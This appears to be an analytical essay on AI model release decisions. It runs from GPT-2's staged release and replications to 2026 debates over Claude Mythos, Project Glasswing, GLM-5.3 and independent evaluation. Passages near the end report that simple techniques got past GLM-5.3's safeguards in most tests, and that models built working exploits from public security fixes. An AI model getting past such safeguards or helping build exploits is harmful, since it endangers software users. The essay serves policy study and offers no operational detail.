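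Because Grover's developers had published their code, Gokaslan and Cohen did not have to write a training program from scratch. They modified Grover's code to train a model in the way OpenAI had described, leaving most of the settings alone. To imitate OpenAI's data, they collected web pages from Reddit links with more than three upvotes. They removed Wikipedia pages, since many tests draw on Wikipedia, and then discarded near-duplicates, very short documents and anything not in English. They tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers about missing details, without success.

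Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most of the texts they tested. That is good evidence of a close copy, though perplexity does not measure how convincing readers find the output. The sample they published starts as an argument against recycling but drifts into a call for people to recycle more.

Gokaslan and colleagues argued that if two beginners could replicate GPT-2, an overwhelming number of others could too, and that releasing the model would help people detect machine-written text. DeepLearning.AI's *How to Share Dangerous AI* reported in 2019 that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated GPT-2. Cohen told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

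The replications show that OpenAI's decision could not keep the capability scarce for long, but OpenAI had expected them and had hoped only to gain some time. A good public copy took about six months to appear, and the Brown students who made it relied on Grover's code, other people's tools for collecting web pages and a large donation of computing power. How long a withheld model stays scarce therefore depends heavily on what others publish.

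### The norm of open publication

Some critics worried less about GPT-2 than about the example OpenAI was setting. EFF pointed to BERT, a language model that Google had chosen to publish in full less than six months earlier and that had already led to much further research. Companies have commercial reasons to keep code and data private, but EFF argued that an open research culture gives them a social incentive to publish. If a respected laboratory withholds a model for safety reasons, others may decide that withholding is acceptable, and the field could come to resemble an arms race between large companies.

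Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of The Gradient, added that openness keeps researchers honest. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Zhang wrote that few people would doubt OpenAI's results, but only because it had published so much work that others could check. A less scrupulous group could make grand claims about a secret model, and nobody could test them.

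Neither critic demanded immediate release to everyone. EFF wanted OpenAI to give academics the full model and to consult a wider group of experts before making decisions about release. Zhang accepted a short delay for particularly dangerous systems and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date. OpenAI's partnerships and staged release partly met both requests, although it still chose the partners and decided when to publish.

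The fear about OpenAI itself proved largely justified. According to Lambert's *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases* (2025), OpenAI was preparing its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in early 2025. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said shortly before that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights (quoted in Willison, 2025). But OpenAI had also become a company with products to sell, and it might have stopped releasing its models even if it had never worried about GPT-2. Because safety concerns and commercial interests both favoured withholding models, the outcome does not show how much either one mattered.

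### Familiarity as a defence

Zhang also distinguished between destructive and deceptive technologies. Society has to restrict access to nuclear weapons because they are just as deadly to people who understand them, but a deceptive technology loses much of its power once people know about it. Stalin's regime could erase executed rivals from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later gave that ability to anyone with a computer, but it did relatively little harm because everyone learned to be suspicious of pictures. Zhang expected the same to happen with machine-written text.

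Eric Zelikman, whose reply to Zhang also appeared in The Gradient, objected that text differs from pictures. People mostly use pictures to support what they say in words, so they can distrust pictures and still communicate. Communicating without trusting text is much harder. Zelikman considered several ways to adapt. Websites could verify that every user is a real person, but this would threaten anonymity, and people could sell verified accounts. Users could listen only to people they already trusted, but this would reinforce echo chambers and make open forums unworkable. They could write longer and more complicated posts, but better models would soon do the same.

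Familiarity with GPT-2 also does little to protect readers from astroturfing. They may doubt a strange news story, but they have no reason to doubt any one of a thousand ordinary comments supporting a new law.

Even if Zhang was right about familiarity, people can learn that a technology exists without being able to download it. OpenAI's announcement had already made GPT-2 famous. Zhang answered that people learn more from things they can see and use, and that few members of the public read OpenAI's research blog. Open-source code had led to a popular website of computer-generated faces and to a portrait that sold at auction for nearly half a million dollars. This is a reasonable case for public demonstrations, but a developer can offer those through central access. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) records that in May 2019 an independent programmer, Adam King, built a website where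 anyone could try the GPT-2 models released by then.

### Publicity and hype

OpenAI let a small number of journalists use the full GPT-2 model before the announcement, while most researchers had no access. The Guardian then told its readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. EFF complained that OpenAI had published only a bullet-point list of risks, not a rigorous assessment, so outsiders could not judge how dangerous the model was. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI's email to journalists was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models. OpenAI's representatives said they were more concerned about text generators in general than about GPT-2, but that distinction did not appear in the headlines.

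Several researchers suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity. François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, called the release an irresponsible publicity stunt, and Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Zachary Lipton (2019), a machine-learning researcher, criticized OpenAI more carefully in a blog post. He thought its concern could well be genuine, and had himself considered machine-written text a risk since 2015, when he trained a model to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he saw GPT-2 as ordinary research, the sort of advance that any of dozens of laboratories might produce within a month or two, so he thought withholding it would achieve nothing.

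Zelikman replied that the results were far from ordinary. GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity on the LAMBADA test from 99 to 8.6. The two claims are compatible, because OpenAI achieved this mostly by applying a familiar method with more data and computing power. A familiar method makes a model easier to copy, which supports Lipton's doubts about withholding it. But the harm a model can do depends on how well it writes, whatever method its developers used. Lipton was also somewhat optimistic about the timing, since Grover appeared after three months and OpenGPT-2 after six.

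A commenter on Lipton's post defended the decision as a way to start a discussion. Lipton answered that a publicity stunt was a poor way to start a serious one. Howard was more sympathetic to the press coverage. The laypeople he spoke to were amazed by GPT-2, and he had warned about the misuse of language models for some time, with little effect. He thought the wider community took the concern seriously only when OpenAI showed what such a model could do.

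OpenAI later published more substantial evidence in its August and November reports, and some observers then gave it credit. Peter Eckersley had been EFF's chief computer scientist when it co-released the 2018 report, and had since moved to the Partnership on AI, which includes OpenAI as a member. He told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had been "a useful experiment". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent for later ones. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had adopted a staged release for Grover, praised the intention but questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted".

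## Where the two sides part and what the evidence shows

### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

Grover's developers argued for releasing text generators because they expected defenders to gain more than attackers. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it feared the opposite. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, both then at Oxford, sets out a way to compare how much a publication helps each side. Its model is a list of factors, not a formula. The model considers only security, so it leaves out scientific or economic benefits that could make a publication worthwhile even if it helps attackers more than defenders.

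How much attackers gain from published research depends partly on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from other attackers. It also depends on whether they read and understand the research and have any further skill or money needed to apply it. Some defensive knowledge also helps attackers, as when a forger studies a published detector to learn how to evade it.

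Publication therefore matters most to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls within it depends on what researchers publish. A new idea mainly helps skilled groups that were already close to finding it, code helps less skilled people, and model weights help those who cannot afford to train the model.

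Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision about publishing they would like the whole field to make. Researchers often say that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it, but Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this argument because every group could make it about every other.

Defenders, too, benefit from knowledge only if they didn't already have it and can use it. Their benefit also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it can be put in place everywhere. With software flaws, all three usually favor defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

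Other weaknesses are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's whole lock system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe thought many misuses of AI would resemble this case, because AI can imitate people and so exploit the ways they deal with each other. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

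The model supports caution when applied to GPT-2 and disinformation. Readers' trust in ordinary text is a social weakness that detectors only partly remedy. Grover's developers found that if someone first filtered Grover's articles through its own detector, the remaining ones were harder to catch unless the detector was trained on many new examples. Large platforms such as Facebook also employed AI researchers who could have built defences without anyone publishing a language model.

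Yet OpenAI found little sign that GPT-2 was misused. This is consistent with the model, which predicts who gains more from a publication but not how much. GPT-2 may have written too badly to be useful to propagandists. Settling the question would require counting machine-written propaganda before and after the release, and no detector was accurate enough for that.

AI that finds software flaws is a harder case. Defenders can patch each flaw, which favours openness, but a model can find thousands at once. Defenders then have to patch them all, while an attacker may need only one.

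Even publishing a patch can help attackers. Mozilla publishes security fixes in the Firefox browser's source code before the updated browser reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave these fixes to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model worked out what each fix repaired and built attacks that could read files and steal passwords when a user merely loaded a web page. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Shevlane and Dafoe had treated software as the easy case partly because patches spread quickly, but an attacker with such a model can act before the patches reach users.

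According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argues that defenders need open tools, so that open-source developers and small security teams have advanced cyber-defence too, not only a few companies with closed models. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that as of 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the model's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to it. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The absence of known attacks is some evidence against the worst predictions, but a month is a short time, and investigators often cannot tell which tool an attacker used.

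Better evidence would come from comparing software projects that scanned their code with such a model before the model's release with similar projects that did not. If attackers broke into the unscanned projects much more often, that would show that early access for defenders matters. If they broke into both groups at the same low rate, the fear of open release would look exaggerated.

### Does withholding buy useful time?

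In 2019, a good public copy of GPT-2 took about six months to appear. By late 2026, open-weight models lagged closed ones by a similar amount of time, though estimates differ.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro and the lag was 93 days, up from 64 when its weights were released a month earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer lag for cybersecurity, using an index from the research group Epoch AI on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

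These figures do not establish that hacking ability spreads more slowly than other abilities. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that an earlier model, released in June, was about four months behind closed models in cybersecurity, where it matched one from February, and about six months behind overall, where it matched one from the previous December.

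The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a cyber lag of six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months more recently. The longer figure came from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI called the gap "preparation time" for defenders.

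The resemblance to 2019 is partly a coincidence. The students copied a particular model, whereas the companies behind today's open-weight models train their own systems. These companies would probably catch up at about the same speed whether or not a rival offered its closed model to the public. A laboratory can still decide who uses its model until they catch up.

Anthropic made such a decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had no plans to release it generally. Instead it gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This was much like the selective sharing described in the 2018 report. The partners were to find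 and fix flaws before less careful people had a similar model. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 more organisations.

The head start ended in two steps. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that new guardrails blocked its answers in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity and usually passed the question to a weaker model.

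Then, in late August, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. According to Blanco, it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in one test, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that malicious actors now had access to a comparable model. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview therefore had about two months before a model of its class was released to the public with safeguards, and nearly five months before one was released with open weights.

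They found far more flaws in that time than they fixed, at least in open-source software. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures quoted on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by early November, 217 of them marked as fixed. Only 15 of those fixes came after early September, when the weights of GLM-5.3 had just come out, so the total at that point was about 200.

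Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they received. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that they had fixed 217 and received another 4,866. Dividing 217 by all 37,966 findings gives less than 1%, which makes the project look worse than it was because most of the findings were unchecked candidates. In October, Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000.

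The ledger also leaves out much of the project. It omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. According to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Outsiders cannot tell how many of these the partners repaired.

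Even so, the open-source figures suggest that the main shortage was of people to check and fix flaws, not of time. Anthropic wrote in May that people could not verify, report and patch flaws as fast as the model found them, and some maintainers asked the company to slow its reports down. Maintainers also have to check reports that they end up rejecting. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's later scanning service. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. A longer delay would have achieved more if more of the money had gone to people who write patches.

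Some critics doubted that the delay was mainly about safety. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, described Anthropic's strategy in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as "scare, hype, release". He traced it to GPT-2, since Dario Amodei and Jack Clark had worked on that announcement before they helped found Anthropic. He also noted that Anthropic's valuation had risen after the warning, and that two months later anyone could buy access to the supposedly dangerous model. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), called the project a fantastic publicity move, disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*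 (2026).

The evidence of danger was nevertheless much stronger than it had been for GPT-2. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes a test in which Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for flaws in Firefox, while Anthropic's previous model produced two in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

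Those results came from Anthropic, but others supported them. AISI, which has tested models since 2023, found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but still thought the restriction was justified.

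The alarm could be accurate even if Marcus is right that Anthropic profited from it. The release of Fable 5 in June is also weak evidence against the alarm, because Fable 5 had guardrails that Mythos Preview lacked. Finding out whether the delay prevented much harm would require Anthropic's partners to publish how many serious flaws they repaired before late August, and investigators to check whether later attacks used flaws that Glasswing had found but nobody had fixed. VulnCheck has provided a little evidence on the second point. It tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and identified two that attackers had exploited.

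### Who should decide, and can anyone trust a developer's motives?

OpenAI and Anthropic each judged the danger of their own model, chose who could use it and decided when to release it. Defenders of this arrangement can argue that the developer knows the model best and can act quickly. Critics want the research community or independent outsiders to have a say, because a developer gains from publicity and from keeping its technology to itself.

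In the autumn of 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that a majority thought machine-learning institutions should review work for potential harms before publication. Respondents trusted international and scientific organisations more than most Western technology companies to shape AI in the public interest. It is much harder, however, to agree on what an institution should refuse to publish than on whether it should review its work.

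NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, tried a mild version in 2020. It required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms to society. Reviewers could flag papers for ethical concerns, and the organisers said they rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on those grounds. The next year NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist of questions, including whether authors had discussed negative effects. Authors usually wrote their statements after finishing the research, when Crootof had warned they would be biased towards publishing. Many had also already posted their papers online, where a conference could not withdraw them.

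In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, recommended that research leaders consider harmful consequences earlier in a project and commend researchers who point them out. It also wanted conferences to set up a separate review process for risky papers. The recommendations were voluntary and gave no one the power to stop a laboratory from releasing a model.

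Meanwhile the leading laboratories largely stopped publishing their best models, so conference rules could no longer affect the most important releases. In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, only through its own service, which was the central access that the 2018 report had described. OpenAI said the service would make it easier to respond to misuse, bring in revenue and spare customers the cost of running such a large model. As with GPT-2, it had reasons of both safety and profit to keep the weights private. The Decoder argues that the industry rejected GPT-2's gradual release and chose instead to test models, add safeguards and then launch them.

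OpenAI's next open-weight language models, called gpt-oss, are a better test of its caution because the company could not withdraw them afterwards. Before releasing them in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could by fine-tuning it on hacking exercises and, with access to a web browser, on tasks related to biological threats. Eric Wallace and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's threshold for high risk. The altered model was slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but not by enough to advance what was publicly available.

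This came much closer to the pre-publication risk assessment described in the 2018 report than OpenAI's list of four possible misuses of GPT-2 had. Other people could examine and dispute the method, but OpenAI had set the threshold itself. Comparing a new model with those already available also has the same weakness as the 2019 credibility study, because many small increases can each look harmless.

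Competitors have not agreed on a rule, but some have adopted similar practices. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It then released the weights for anyone to alter. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. GLM-5.3 went through a form of staged release, but its developer still lost control of it. Government testers could not have prevented this. CAISI, for example, published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after Z.ai had released that model's weights.

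In late 2026 the two American laboratories let outsiders look more closely at their work. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays.

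These terms are better than those of 2019, when OpenAI's partners needed written approval to publish their studies of GPT-2. They make it harder for a laboratory to exaggerate a danger for publicity or play one down before a launch. But the laboratories still choose their evaluators and make the final decision on release. A public disagreement between an evaluator and a laboratory over a profitable release would be a real test of the arrangement.
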